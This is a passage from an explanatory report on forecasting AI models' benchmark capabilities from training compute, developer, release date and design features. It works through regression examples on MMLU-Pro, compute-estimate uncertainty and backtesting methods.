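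Which data are missing matters more than the percentage missing, because whether a compute figure exists depends on whether the model is open, who made it and when. A forecaster who drops the incomplete rows will be predicting a new closed model from open models and older closed ones. If closed developers have learned to get more capability from the same compute, the predictions will be too low, and the forecaster won't be able to tell from the remaining data. Filling the gaps with an average for similar models has the same weakness, since the models without figures may differ from those with them. Choosing the ECI as the target fills in many of the missing capability results, but not the missing compute.

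Costa also compared two versions of METR's measure, using the seven models with results on both. For version 1.1, METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, according to *METR time horizons now 10x year*. If the new version had multiplied every time horizon by the same amount, a line relating the logarithms of the results would have had a slope of 1. The slope was 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390.

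If one model's time horizon was 16 times another's on the old version, it would be about 28 times as long on the new one, with an interval of 17 to 47 times. A data set that switches versions partway through would therefore mix progress in AI with a change in the test. Seven models are also too few to estimate the relationship between the two versions well. Costa calculates that about 31 would be needed for an 80% chance of detecting a slope that differs from 1 by 10%.

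The scale used for scores can matter as much as the benchmark version. For six models tested on both MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, the slope between the two sets of scores was 0.976 in logits and 1.312 in raw percentages. A forecaster should use one version of a benchmark throughout if possible, and otherwise link the versions using models tested on both.

### Developer

The developer's identity is known earlier and with more certainty than any other metadata. It stands in for many things outsiders can't see, such as training data quality, the company's methods and the skill of its staff. These can matter a great deal, and may explain why GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4 despite using a fifth of the training compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports a suspicion that Grok 4 lacked algorithmic improvements that other companies had made.

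A developer's name helps predict a model's capabilities only if the data include the developer's earlier models. The start-up Magic reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it had matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about one-fiftieth of the compute. A baseline with no data on earlier Magic models would have to treat the company as an average small developer, and would greatly underestimate such a model. Developers also change their methods, so even a long record of past models may be misleading.

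Some models have two developers, because one company took another company's base model and trained it further. The base model's developer may explain more of the model's capabilities than the company that released it, so the table should record both developers.

### Release date

A model's release date is exact once the model is out, if everyone agrees on what counts as release. Pimpale and colleagues use the day a model officially becomes available to the public. A forecaster could instead use the date of the announcement or of the start of a limited preview, but has to apply the same rule to every model.

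Before release, a model has only a planned release date, which may change. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, each month of delay adds 1.2 points to a forecast based on date. That increase makes sense if the developer is using the time to improve the model, but not if the finished model is waiting for a safety review or more chips.

Pimpale and colleagues suggest that a model's date helps predict its capability because it reflects both better algorithms and growing compute. The date itself has no effect. Algorithms and compute have advanced together for years, so their effects are hard to separate. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* examined 231 models and noted that their performance alone did not make clear how much of the improvement came from scale and how much from efficiency.

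Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. For instance, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU with about the same training compute. Better data may account for most of the efficiency gain, and some improvements in method help mainly at large scale. The estimate also depends on post-training, for which there are few public compute figures.

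If the central estimates are right, frontier developers have been gaining fivefold a year from compute and tenfold from efficiency. A prediction based on release date assumes that both trends will continue, so it will overestimate the capabilities of a model from a company that is short of chips and underestimate them for a company that has suddenly acquired many more. Release date can still be the better predictor for frontier models, partly because it is available for all of them.

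### Architecture and training design

Compute, developer and release period together accounted for 53% of the variation in Mertens and colleagues' MMLU-Pro data, leaving 47% that a model's design might help explain. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) measured how much design details improve predictions. They collected 92 open base models with 11 million to 110 billion parameters and recorded details such as the number of layers and the share of computer code in the training data. They used decision trees to predict benchmark scores, first from parameter and training token counts alone and then with the extra details. This table gives the average prediction error in percentage points.

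| Benchmark | Guessing the median | Parameters and tokens | With design features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 12.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 15.7 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 11.8 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| LAMBADA (predicting a missing word) | 16.9 | 9.5 | 6.9 |

Across all the benchmarks, design features reduced the error by 3% to 28%. On MMLU, knowing the number of parameters and tokens reduced the error by about 8 points, and adding the design features reduced it by less than half a point more.

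An outsider predicting before release would probably gain even less than this. Liu and colleagues derived some of the extra features from text they generated with the models, which requires access to them. They also predicted each model's performance from a random selection of other models, including later ones, and their method can't extrapolate beyond the range of model sizes in its training data. The study left out mixture-of-experts models and all models with post-training, which excludes nearly all of today's frontier models.

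The models' training data mattered more than the details of their architecture. Models with more than about 20–25% code in that data did better at programming and worse on several language tests. Technical choices, such as how a model encodes each word's position, had small effects on average.

More recent work suggests that the best data mix depends on a model's size. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which documents a family of open models, compared three candidate mixes. In 1.5-billion-parameter training runs, a mix rich in worked examples of questions and answers had the best average over 13 benchmarks, and one rich in web text had the worst. *K2-Horizon* then predicted that the order would reverse at every larger size examined. The developers based the data for most of their models on the web-heavy mix. A single coefficient for "share of web text" would miss such a reversal.

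A table of released models can't isolate the effect of architecture, because the models also differ in size, training data, data order and post-training. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) instead trained 64 models from scratch at three sizes, with the same data in the same order. It compared them before post-training so that differences in post-training wouldn't be mistaken for differences in architecture.

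For most baselines, it is enough to record a few design features.

**Parameter count and mixture-of-experts design** matter mainly because they affect the compute estimate. The largest K2-Horizon model has 375 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion for each token. Using the larger number in the 6ND formula would overstate the model's compute sixteenfold and, on the steeper slope, raise a predicted score from 50% to 72%.

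A yes-or-no entry for reasoning training is crude but better than nothing. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* points out that reasoning models arrived at about the same time as heavier reinforcement learning and greater use of inference compute. The entry therefore reflects all three, though a model can have more of one than another.

**Base-model family.** Public data sets often list several versions of the same model. Mertens and colleagues found that 770 entries on one leaderboard came from only 211 base models. Treating such entries as independent would overstate a baseline's certainty, and testing the baseline on models from the same families it was fitted to would overstate its accuracy.

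Developers of openly downloadable models usually publish the architecture, but not always enough information to calculate compute. OpenAI describes *gpt-oss* in detail, down to the number of attention heads, but gives the amount of training text only as "trillions of tokens". Outsiders know far less about a closed model before its release.

| Feature | What outsiders usually know about a closed model before release |
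|---|---|
| Developer | Known from the first announcement |
| Release date | Approximate, and often wrong |
| Reasoning training | Often a safe guess from the developer's recent models |
| Base-model family | Sometimes suggested by the name |
| Total parameters | Rarely disclosed; Musk's announcements are an exception |
| Active parameters, tokens, data mix and compute | Almost never disclosed |

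The official trying to forecast Grok 4.7's capabilities could enter the developer with confidence, the date and total parameter count provisionally, and compute only as a wide range.

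## Fitting a simple baseline, with a worked example

A forecaster with a table of past models can fit a baseline by linear regression, which finds the weighted sum of the inputs that comes closest to the measured results. Mertens and colleagues used one to predict the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 non-reasoning models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It is a good example because it uses compute, developer and release date, and is small enough to work through by hand. Leaving out architecture probably makes it slightly less accurate, given the modest gains that Liu and colleagues got from design features.

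Most of the scores come from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which tested open models under the same conditions. Another 87 models come from a second leaderboard, where some scores came from the developers. The researchers collected training token counts by hand and calculated compute as 6ND. They assigned each fine-tuned model the same compute as its base model, so two versions of one base model can have identical compute and very different scores.

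### Correcting scores for guessing

Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten possible answers, so a model that guesses at random gets about 10%. The regression uses scores normalised to remove this:

normalised score = (raw score − 10%) / (100% − 10%)

After rescaling, random guessing scores 0% and a perfect model still scores 100%, as Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains. DeepSeek (2024) reported a raw score of 75.9% for DeepSeek-V3, which becomes (75.9 − 10) / 90 = 73.2%.

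The correction is slightly too small. The user ekurtic pointed out in *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense* that about 17% of the questions have only three to nine options, so guessing scores a little more than 10%. This hardly affects strong models but can matter for weak ones. If the true guessing rate were 11%, a raw score of 12% would normalise to 1.1% instead of 2.2%, a difference of 0.69 on the logit scale. That is as large as the regression's estimate of the whole industry's efficiency progress between 2023 and early 2025.

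### The equation

Y = β₀ + β × log₁₀(C) + δ + ν + ε

Y is the logit of the normalised score, C is training compute in FLOP, and β is the slope, 0.789 for each tenfold increase in compute.

The period effect, δ, depends on when the model came out. It is zero for models from October 2022 to September 2023, the reference period, 0.702 for models from October 2023 to June 2024, and 0.692 for models from July 2024 to March 2025. These values represent the whole field's progress in getting more capability from the same compute.

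The developer effect, ν, works the same way. Ten major developers each have their own value, and the others fall into small, medium and large groups. Small developers are the reference group.

The constant, β₀, is −21.10 and sets the height of the line. It is the logit for a small developer's 2023 model trained with a single arithmetic operation, so it has no practical meaning on its own.

The last term, ε, is the model's residual, which includes everything the other terms leave out. Nobody knows it before testing, so a forecaster sets it to zero. Fitting the equation means finding the values of β₀, β, δ and ν that minimize the sum of the squared residuals.

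### Converting effects into compute

An effect of 0.692 logits is hard to picture. Mertens and colleagues convert such effects into *compute factors*, which give the increase in compute that would have raised the score by the same amount. Multiplying compute by M adds β × log₁₀(M) to the logit. Setting this equal to δ and solving for M gives:

M = 10^(δ/β)

For the latest period, M = 10^(0.692/0.789) ≈ 7.5. A developer in the first period would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute to match a model from the latest period. The midpoints of the two periods are just over a year and a half apart, so efficiency rose roughly 3.5-fold a year. That is well below Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold but within its range of twofold to fiftyfold.

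All of the estimated gain came between the first and second periods, and the third period's effect is slightly lower than the second's. It would be a mistake to conclude that progress stopped in mid-2024, because the standard errors of the two effects, 0.18 and 0.13, are much larger than the difference between them. (A *standard error* is the typical size of the error in an estimate.)

### Two predictions by hand

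The highest-scoring model in the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the highest-scoring in the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. The paper puts their compute at 10^23.9 and 10^27.6 FLOP, respectively.

| | GPT-4.5 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | −21.10 | −21.10 |
| Compute | 0.789 × 27.6 = 21.776 | 0.789 × 23.9 = 18.857 |
| Period | 0.692 | 0 |
| Developer | 0.805 | 0.535 |
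| Predicted logit | 2.17 | −1.71 |
| Predicted score | 90% | 15% |
| Measured score | 84.6% | 30.2% |
| Residual in logits | −0.47 | +0.87 |

The logistic function converts each predicted logit into a score. The GPT-4.5 prediction is about 5 points too high, and the Llama 2 70B prediction is half the measured score. GPT-4.5 performed as if OpenAI had used a quarter of the compute the paper assumes, and Llama 2 70B performed as if Meta had used almost 13 times the assumed amount.

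Both models were in the data used to fit the equation, so these predictions aren't forecasts. GPT-4.5's score helped set the OpenAI effect that was then used to predict it. The fewer models a developer has in the data, the more this makes the equation look more accurate than it is. If OpenAI had only one model in the data, the OpenAI effect would be set to match that model's score exactly, and the residual would be zero. Measuring forecasting error requires testing the equation on models released after the ones used to fit it.

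### Changing the sample

Mertens and colleagues also fitted the equation to the major developers' models alone, then separately to the half of those models with more compute and the half with less. Three of the four versions can be applied to GPT-4.5.

| Models in the fit | Number | Slope | OpenAI effect | Prediction for GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 809 | 0.789 | 0.805 | 90% |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.885 | −0.913 | 92% |
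| Major developers, more compute | 61 | 0.467 | 2.726 | 85% |

The last prediction is −14.67 + 0.467 × 27.6 + 0.799 + 2.726 = 1.74. It is almost exactly right, but a forecaster who chose that version because it matched the actual result would be using hindsight.

The three predictions differ by 7 points even though they use the same facts about the model, and the gap grows as compute goes further beyond the range of the data. The second version predicts that an OpenAI model with ten times GPT-4.5's assumed compute would get 3.5% of questions wrong, while the third predicts almost 10%.

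The OpenAI effect changes sign between versions because the reference group changes. In the full data, the reference is small developers. The other two versions have no small developers and use Nvidia as the reference. Effects from one version therefore can't be combined with a slope or constant from another.

### GPT-4.5's compute is a guess

The paper's figure for GPT-4.5, 10^27.6 FLOP (about 4 × 10²⁷), is probably much too high. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At 40% of peak speed, this gives between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even 100,000 chips running at peak speed for 165 days would reach only about a third of the paper's figure. In a separate list of large models, Epoch AI gives a lower estimate of 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which it grades as low-precision.

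This table puts each figure into the full-sample equation and leaves everything else unchanged.

| Assumed compute for GPT-4.5 | Predicted score |
|---|---|
| 4 × 10²⁷ (the paper) | 90% |
| 5.6 × 10²⁶ (chips, upper estimate) | 82% |
| 1.2 × 10²⁶ (chips, lower estimate) | 73% |
| 6.4 × 10²⁵ (Epoch AI's list) | 68% |

The measured 84.6% falls between the first two. Correcting GPT-4.5's compute in the data would also change the fitted coefficients, including the OpenAI effect, so the table doesn't show which figure is right. Changing the compute estimate can move the prediction by 22 points, three times as much as changing the sample.

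The paper's figure comes from LifeArchitect.ai. Thompson (2026), who runs the site and is not the paper's co-author of the same surname, says it estimates undisclosed model sizes from evidence including prices, chip supply, rumours, private contacts and jumps in scores on benchmarks such as MMLU-Pro. Some of the compute figures may therefore depend partly on the scores that the regression uses them to predict. A closed model that scores surprisingly well will tend to get a higher compute estimate, which moves it closer to the fitted line and makes compute look like a better predictor than it is.

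The site has estimated some parameter counts correctly. Thompson put both Grok-3 and Grok-4 at 3 trillion parameters, and Musk later confirmed this. But compute also depends on the number of tokens and active parameters, which xAI has not disclosed.

Only 16 of the 809 models rely on the site's estimates. The problem mostly affects predictions for large closed models, which are usually the ones regulators care about.

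### Developer effects

This table converts the full-sample developer effects into compute factors relative to small developers.

| Developer | Effect (logits) | Standard error | Compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.412 | 0.070 | 61 |
| Microsoft | 1.407 | 0.086 | 60.5 |
| 01-AI | 1.071 | 0.159 | 23 |
| xAI | 0.890 | 0.745 | 13 |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 0.692 | 10 |
| Anthropic | 0.740 | 0.663 | 9 |
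| Qwen (Alibaba) | 0.667 | 0.198 | 7 |
| Google | 0.627 | 0.198 | 6 |
| Meta | 0.535 | 0.278 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 0.224 | 2.3 |

The estimates for xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic are very uncertain. OpenAI's effect has a 95% interval from about −0.55 to 2.16. If the slope is exactly 0.789, OpenAI could be anywhere from a fifth as efficient as a small developer to about 550 times as efficient. The paper's main rule for choosing major developers required more than three models in the data, but the researchers made exceptions for these three companies because their models were well known and performed well.

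Much of this uncertainty probably comes from the slope. OpenAI's models used far more compute than those of small developers, so comparing them means extending the line a long way. The slope has a standard error of 0.192, so if the typical gap in compute were 3.5 powers of ten, the slope alone would give the OpenAI effect a standard error of about 0.67, close to the reported 0.692. If the estimated slope were too steep, the estimated OpenAI effect would then be too low, and the two errors would largely cancel in a prediction for an OpenAI model of the usual size. The effects are therefore safer for forecasting than for ranking companies.

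DeepSeek's low position may partly reflect how the researchers counted parameters. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion process each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The paper's compute figure of 10^25.8 matches 6ND only if N includes all 671 billion. Counting only the active parameters gives 10^24.5, about 18 times less. Overstating a company's compute makes it look less efficient than it is. To use DeepSeek's effect for a new model, a forecaster should either count all of that model's parameters too, or correct the data and refit.

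The effects of Nvidia and Microsoft may not apply to every size of model, even though they look precise. Nvidia has the highest effect in the full sample, but in the version fitted to the major developers' larger models, every other company is at least 2 logits above it. This reversal may be due to a very small number of large Nvidia models. Mertens and colleagues also suggest that company effects could reflect the use of teacher models, whose training compute isn't counted in the student model's total.

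### How much the inputs account for

The full-sample regression accounts for just over half of the variation in logit scores (R² = 0.526). The typical error is proportional to the square root of the unexplained share, and √(1 − 0.526) is 0.69, so using all three inputs makes the typical error only 31% smaller than guessing the average every time.

Mertens and colleagues divided the R² between the inputs with a *Shapley decomposition*, which averages what each input adds over every order in which the inputs can enter the equation. The order matters because the inputs overlap. Large companies use a lot of compute, so the R² that compute adds depends on whether it enters before or after the developer. Suppose compute alone gives an R² of 0.40, developer alone gives 0.25 and both together give 0.50. Compute adds 0.40 if it enters first and 0.25 if it enters second, so its share is the average,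 0.325. The developer's share is the remaining 0.175.

Compute accounted for 32% of the variation in the full sample and 45% among major developers alone. Across the four samples, the developer accounted for 14–34% and shared progress over time for 3–10%. The remaining 32–47% was specific to individual models.

That last share limits how accurate any forecast from these inputs can be. It includes the effects of fine-tuning, specialisation, failed experiments and changes in a company's methods that a single developer effect can't capture.

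### From a 41-fold gap to a range

The paper also expresses model-specific differences as multiples of compute, using the residuals of the ten major developers' models after accounting for developer and period. A model at the 10th percentile of these residuals would have needed 41 times as much compute as a model at the 90th percentile to perform equally well.

Reversing the compute-factor formula turns this gap back into logits:

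0.789 × log₁₀(41) = 0.789 × 1.613 ≈ 1.27

If the residuals are roughly symmetrical around zero, the 80% of models between those percentiles fall within about 0.64 logits of their predictions. A central prediction of 50% has a logit of 0, so its range is −0.64 to +0.64, or about 35% to 65%. The same width in logits covers fewer percentage points near the top or bottom of the scale.

| Central prediction | Range for the middle 80% of models |
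|---|---|
| 20% | 12% to 32% |
| 50% | 35% to 65% |
| 80% | 68% to 88% |
| 90% | 83% to 94% |

GPT-4.5's measured score falls inside its range of 82% to 94%. Llama 2 70B scored 30.2%, outside its range of 9% to 26%. About one model in five should fall outside its range.

If the residuals follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is 0.64 / 1.28 ≈ 0.50 logits, and a 95% range around a prediction of 50% runs from 27% to 73%. The 10.2-point error that Pimpale and colleagues found with training compute would imply a similar range, although they used other benchmarks and tested their predictions on newer models.

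A real forecast needs a wider range, because the new model's compute is uncertain too. Take an estimate with Epoch AI's "Likely" grade, which has a 90% interval of a factor of 10 either way. A tenfold error moves the logit by 0.789, so the standard deviation from compute is 0.789 / 1.645 ≈ 0.48. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(0.50² + 0.48²) ≈ 0.69

The 80% range around a prediction of 50% then becomes 29% to 71%. This range still leaves out uncertainty in the coefficients, and it relies on residuals from the models used to fit the equation, which tend to be smaller than errors on new models. Choosing a different benchmark can also widen the range. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles was 186-fold. Estimating the chance that a model crosses a danger threshold requires the whole range,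 and its width matters most when the central prediction is near the threshold.

### What "80–90% explained by compute" means

The paper's best-known result is that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026) repeats it in its summary of the study. Readers could easily take this to mean that compute predicts a frontier model's score with 80–90% accuracy, which would be hard to reconcile with an R² of 0.526.

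The figure comes from dividing up a score that is already known. For the best model in a period, the researchers added up the contributions of compute, shared progress, developer and the model's own residual, then calculated each one's share of the total. Compute's share was 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5. The residual is the difference between the measured score and the equation's prediction, so the parts always add up to the measured score, even when the prediction is poor.

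The rise from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 shows the difference. The measured gain was 2.5 logits. According to the paper, compute contributed +2.9, shared progress +0.7, the change of developer +0.3 and the two models' residuals −1.3 (with small rounding differences). Compute therefore accounts for more than the entire gain. But a forecaster could not have known the −1.3 in advance. Even with Llama's score, GPT-4.5's compute and every coefficient, the forecaster would have predicted a gain of 3.9 logits and a score of 95%, or about 5% of questions wrong. GPT-4.5 got about 15% wrong.

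The two models also differ about 5,000-fold in the paper's compute figures, a gap so large that compute is bound to dominate. Competing models from the same period are much closer in compute. A fivefold difference, roughly the gap between GPT-5 and Grok 4, corresponds to 0.55 logits, less than half the 1.27 that separates the 90th and 10th percentiles of model-specific efficiency. Compute can therefore account for most of the progress over several years and still poorly predict which of this month's releases will score higher.

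### Applying the equation to newer models

When Mertens and colleagues added back the ten reasoning models they had excluded, including OpenAI's o1, the variance shares didn't change, but progress at the frontier depended less on compute.

Most frontier models now reason before answering, so this omission is serious. GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 on many practical tasks with less training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). The article estimates that reasoning techniques let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute, though this rough figure varies between benchmarks. A forecaster could use it as a makeshift correction by adding 0.789 to a reasoning model's predicted logit.

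The two compute estimates for Grok 4.7 were 1.5 × 10²⁵ and 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With the xAI effect and the latest period effect, the equation predicts normalised scores of 59% and 82%. The reasoning correction raises these to 76% and 91%. The lower prediction in each pair is hard to believe for a flagship model from late 2026, since GPT-4.5 had already reached 84.6% in early 2025. Part of the problem is that the equation has no period effect after March 2025, and using the latest one assumes no efficiency gains since then.

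The best models are also close to saturating MMLU-Pro, so even an accurate prediction of their scores would reveal little about how they differ. A forecaster can refit the equation with the ECI in place of Y. The ECI needs no logit transformation, because its formula already accounts for benchmark scores flattening near their limits. β is then the number of ECI points gained from ten times as much compute, and M = 10^(δ/β) still holds. The new version should include more recent periods and a yes-or-no term for reasoning.

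## Testing the baseline on later models

The ranges in the MMLU-Pro example came from the equation's errors on the same 809 models that Mertens and colleagues used to fit it, but a forecaster needs to know how large the errors will be on models that don't exist yet. The usual way to estimate this is to set aside some past models, fit the equation to the rest, and compare its predictions with the actual results for the models set aside.

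### Why a good fit flatters a forecast

The coefficients that fit past models best partly reflect accidents of those particular models. A standard approximation gives the size of this effect. If σ is the true scatter around the line, a rule with p coefficients fitted to n models has:

typical error on the fitted models ≈ σ√(1 − p/n)

typical error on new models of the same kind ≈ σ√(1 + p/n)

The MMLU-Pro equation has 16 coefficients fitted to 809 models, so the second error is only about 2% larger than the first. It is 53% larger for a line with two coefficients fitted to five frontier models.

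The approximation also assumes that the models are independent and that new ones resemble old ones. Neither is true here, because many of the 809 models share a base model and training methods change from year to year. Researchers also tend to try several versions of a rule and keep the one that fits best.

A high R² on past data doesn't show how well a baseline will predict later models. Pimpale and colleagues fitted a straight line to predict chatbots' popularity ratings from training compute and got an R² above 0.91. They then tested six forecasting methods on later models, and the one that used this line had the largest error.

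### Three ways to hide models

A *random holdout* hides a randomly chosen subset of the models, say a tenth. This works well when old and new data come from the same source, but here it makes the task too easy. The baseline would estimate the period effect for a hidden model from early 2025 using other models from early 2025, which nobody forecasting in 2024 could have had. The fitting data may also include the hidden model's sister models. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) makes the same objection to shuffling dated test questions and recommends the *backtests* that financial analysts use.

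Backtesting means picking a cut-off date, fitting the rule to models released before it, and predicting the ECI of models released afterwards. A strict backtest would use ECI scores and compute estimates as they stood at the cut-off, because someone forecasting at that date would have had only those. This is hard to arrange, because later results can change both figures for past models.

The remaining option is to hide all of one developer's models and predict them from everyone else's. This is the right test for a newcomer such as Magic, because the rule has no developer effect to use. In the MMLU-Pro equation, the effects of the ten major developers have a standard deviation of 0.36 logits. Adding this to the model-specific scatter of 0.50 gives:

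√(0.50² + 0.36²) ≈ 0.62

The 80% range around a prediction of 50% then widens from 35–65% to 31–69%. The true widening is probably smaller, because some of the 0.36 comes from error in estimating the effects.

For Grok 4.7, the most relevant test is a backtest that keeps xAI's earlier models in the fitting data.

### High accuracy on BIG-bench, until the test got harder

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, showed how much the choice of test matters. They collected 56,143 results for 51 models from six families on 313 tasks from BIG-bench, a large set of tasks contributed by many researchers. They then trained several kinds of statistical model to predict a score from the model family, number of parameters, task, and number of worked examples in the prompt.

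A small neural network reached an R² of 0.95 on a random holdout. But the data often included the same model's results on the same task with one and three worked examples, so the result with two was easy to guess. The researchers then hid larger and larger blocks of results.

| Hidden results | Neural network: R² | Neural network: RMSE (points) | Decision trees: R² | Decision trees: RMSE (points) |
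|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 0.95 | 5.0 | 0.95 | 5.0 |
| Everything for a given model on a given task | 0.93 | 6.2 | 0.91 | 6.8 |
| Everything for a given family on a given task | 0.89 | 7.4 | 0.82 | 9.5 |
| A third of the families on a third of the tasks | 0.86 | 8.4 | 0.77 | 10.7 |

The two methods tied on the random holdout, so that test gave no hint that decision trees would do worse on the harder ones.

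Predicting larger models was harder still. With the largest GPT-3 model hidden, R² was 0.70 and the RMSE was 13 points. With the largest PaLM model hidden, R² was 0.15 and the RMSE was 27 points. PaLM was probably harder to predict because the data still contained models from other families that were larger than GPT-3, but none close to the size of PaLM.

Ye and colleagues also used a tenth of PaLM's hidden results to help choose the predictor's settings, but not to fit it. This alone cut the error from 27 points to 19. A backtest can therefore look much too good if researchers adjust their method after seeing some of the answers.

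Even the hardest of these tests didn't hide a family completely, and none divided the models by date. The study therefore provides little evidence of how well the method would have predicted a new company's first model.

### Six methods on 38 models

Pimpale and colleagues divided models by date in their backtest. They used 38 open models from Hugging Face's leaderboard, scored on six benchmarks: IFEval (following instructions), BBH (hard tasks from BIG-bench), MATH Level 5, GPQA, MUSR (reasoning about long stories) and MMLU-Pro.

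Their two simplest methods predict a benchmark score directly from compute or release date by fitting an S-shaped curve. The other four are *two-step methods*, which first predict a general measure of capability and then convert it into a benchmark score. The measure is either PC-1, the first principal component of the benchmark scores, or the model's *Elo rating* on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose which of two models' answers they prefer.

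Elo ratings come from chess. In the standard formula, the chance that people prefer model A to model B depends only on the gap between their ratings:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A − B)/400))

Qwen2.5-72B has an Elo rating of 1259 in the data and Llama 2 70B has 1093. The 166-point gap implies that people would prefer the Qwen model's answer about 72% of the time. Elo ratings have no maximum, so they don't saturate as benchmarks do. But a rating is only meaningful relative to the other models on the site at the time.

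The two steps from release date through Elo are:

Elo = c × date + d

score = σ(e × Elo + f)

Substituting the first equation into the second gives σ(ec × date + ed + f), the same S-shaped function of date that the one-step method uses. Any advantage must therefore come from the data used to fit it. The one-step method uses only the few frontier models, while the two-step method uses them for the first equation and all the models for the second. Elo and PC-1 are also probably less noisy than a score on one benchmark.

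For the backtest, the researchers sorted the models by release date into four groups of nine or ten. They tested each method on every group after the first, fitting it each time to all the earlier groups (an *expanding window*). On each benchmark, they counted errors only for frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model (or, for the compute methods, no model with less compute) had beaten. The table gives the RMSE in percentage points.

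| Method | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly to the benchmark score | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

If the errors follow a bell curve, an RMSE of 8.2 percentage points means that a model predicted to score 60% has a 95% chance of scoring between 44% and 76%.

Release date did better here than in the same researchers' test on all the models, where its error was 14.6 points, compared with 10.2 for compute. Developers release small and large models at the same time, and a prediction based only on date gives them the same score. For example, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5-72B both came out in September 2024 but scored 17% and 56% on MMLU-Pro. The Qwen model used over 100 times as much compute, so they are easy to distinguish by compute.

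Counting only frontier models removes most of the small ones, so the differences that remain largely reflect better methods and data, which compute doesn't capture but date does. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, from 2024, scored 40% on MMLU-Pro, while Llama 2 70B, from 2023, scored 24% with more than seven times the compute. Date is therefore a good input for predicting how capable the best model will be next summer. It is less reliable for a named model, because nobody knows whether that model will reach the frontier.

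The differences between methods are based on very few results. Applying the researchers' definition to their published MMLU-Pro scores puts nine of the 38 models on the frontier by date. Five of these are in the first group, which leaves four to test. With so few, one or two bad predictions could explain the 19.7, and there is no good reason to think 8.2 is really better than 9.5. The compute and date columns also cover partly different models, because each input has its own frontier.

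The researchers note that some test periods lasted only two months, so the backtest is weak evidence of how accurate forecasts a year ahead would be. The backtest also predates most reasoning models, and "frontier" here means the best of 38 open models. For their 2026 forecasts, the researchers chose to predict Elo from date and then capabilities from Elo, because nearly all leading models had an Elo rating.

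### Two rules that any method should beat

The "no change" and "continue the trend" rules are easy to try on the four MMLU-Pro frontier models from the backtest. In this table, "no change" predicts that each new model's score will equal the previous record, and "continue the trend" extends a line through the previous two records to the new model's release date.

| Model | Release | Measured | No change | Continue the trend |
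|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-32B | February 2024 | 45% | 41% | 49% |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 52% | 45% | 48% |
| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 54% | 52% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 56% | 54% | 58% |

The RMSE is 4.3 points for "no change" and 3.3 for "continue the trend". These can't be compared directly with the 8.2 points for the best of the six methods, because that figure averages over six benchmarks, including MATH Level 5, where the record jumped from 7% to 25% with Llama 3 70B. The simple rules also had the advantage of being updated after every record. Still, they are a demanding baseline, and the backtest by Pimpale and colleagues didn't include a "no change" rule. Its date-based methods are more elaborate ways of continuing the trend.

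The "no change" prediction is always too low in this table because every model in it set a record. It would be more accurate for ordinary releases, many of which are no better than the developer's last model.

In a related problem, Thomas and colleagues found that recent results predict scores better than old ones. They tested 19 open models on dated questions from 12 data sets and predicted each model's score on the next year's questions. Using the latest year's score as the prediction gave about a third less error than using the average of all previous years. For monthly predictions, methods that modelled the trend did even better. The models stayed the same while the questions changed, so these figures don't apply to new models.

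Trends are much less useful for single tasks. The 2022 blog post *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* compared each task's improvement from a small model to a medium one with its improvement from the medium model to a large one. For PaLM, the first gain accounted for only 4% of the variation in the second. Commenters objected that each comparison used very few models and that scores on individual tasks are noisy. If the medium model scores too high on a task by chance, the first gain looks larger and the second smaller, so noise alone would make the two gains negatively correlated. A correlation near zero may therefore hide a weak positive trend. The result is still a good reason to forecast an index instead of one small task.

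### Predicting the upper boundary

Developers and hobbyists fine-tune the same base model in many different ways, with very different results. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, therefore predicted the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at a given amount of compute. This is the 98th percentile, or 0.98 quantile. They modelled it as:

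q(z) = y₀ + L × σ(a + βz)

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of the base model's pre-training compute, y₀ is the lowest possible value of the boundary, and y₀ + L is the highest. β can't be negative, so the boundary never falls as compute rises.

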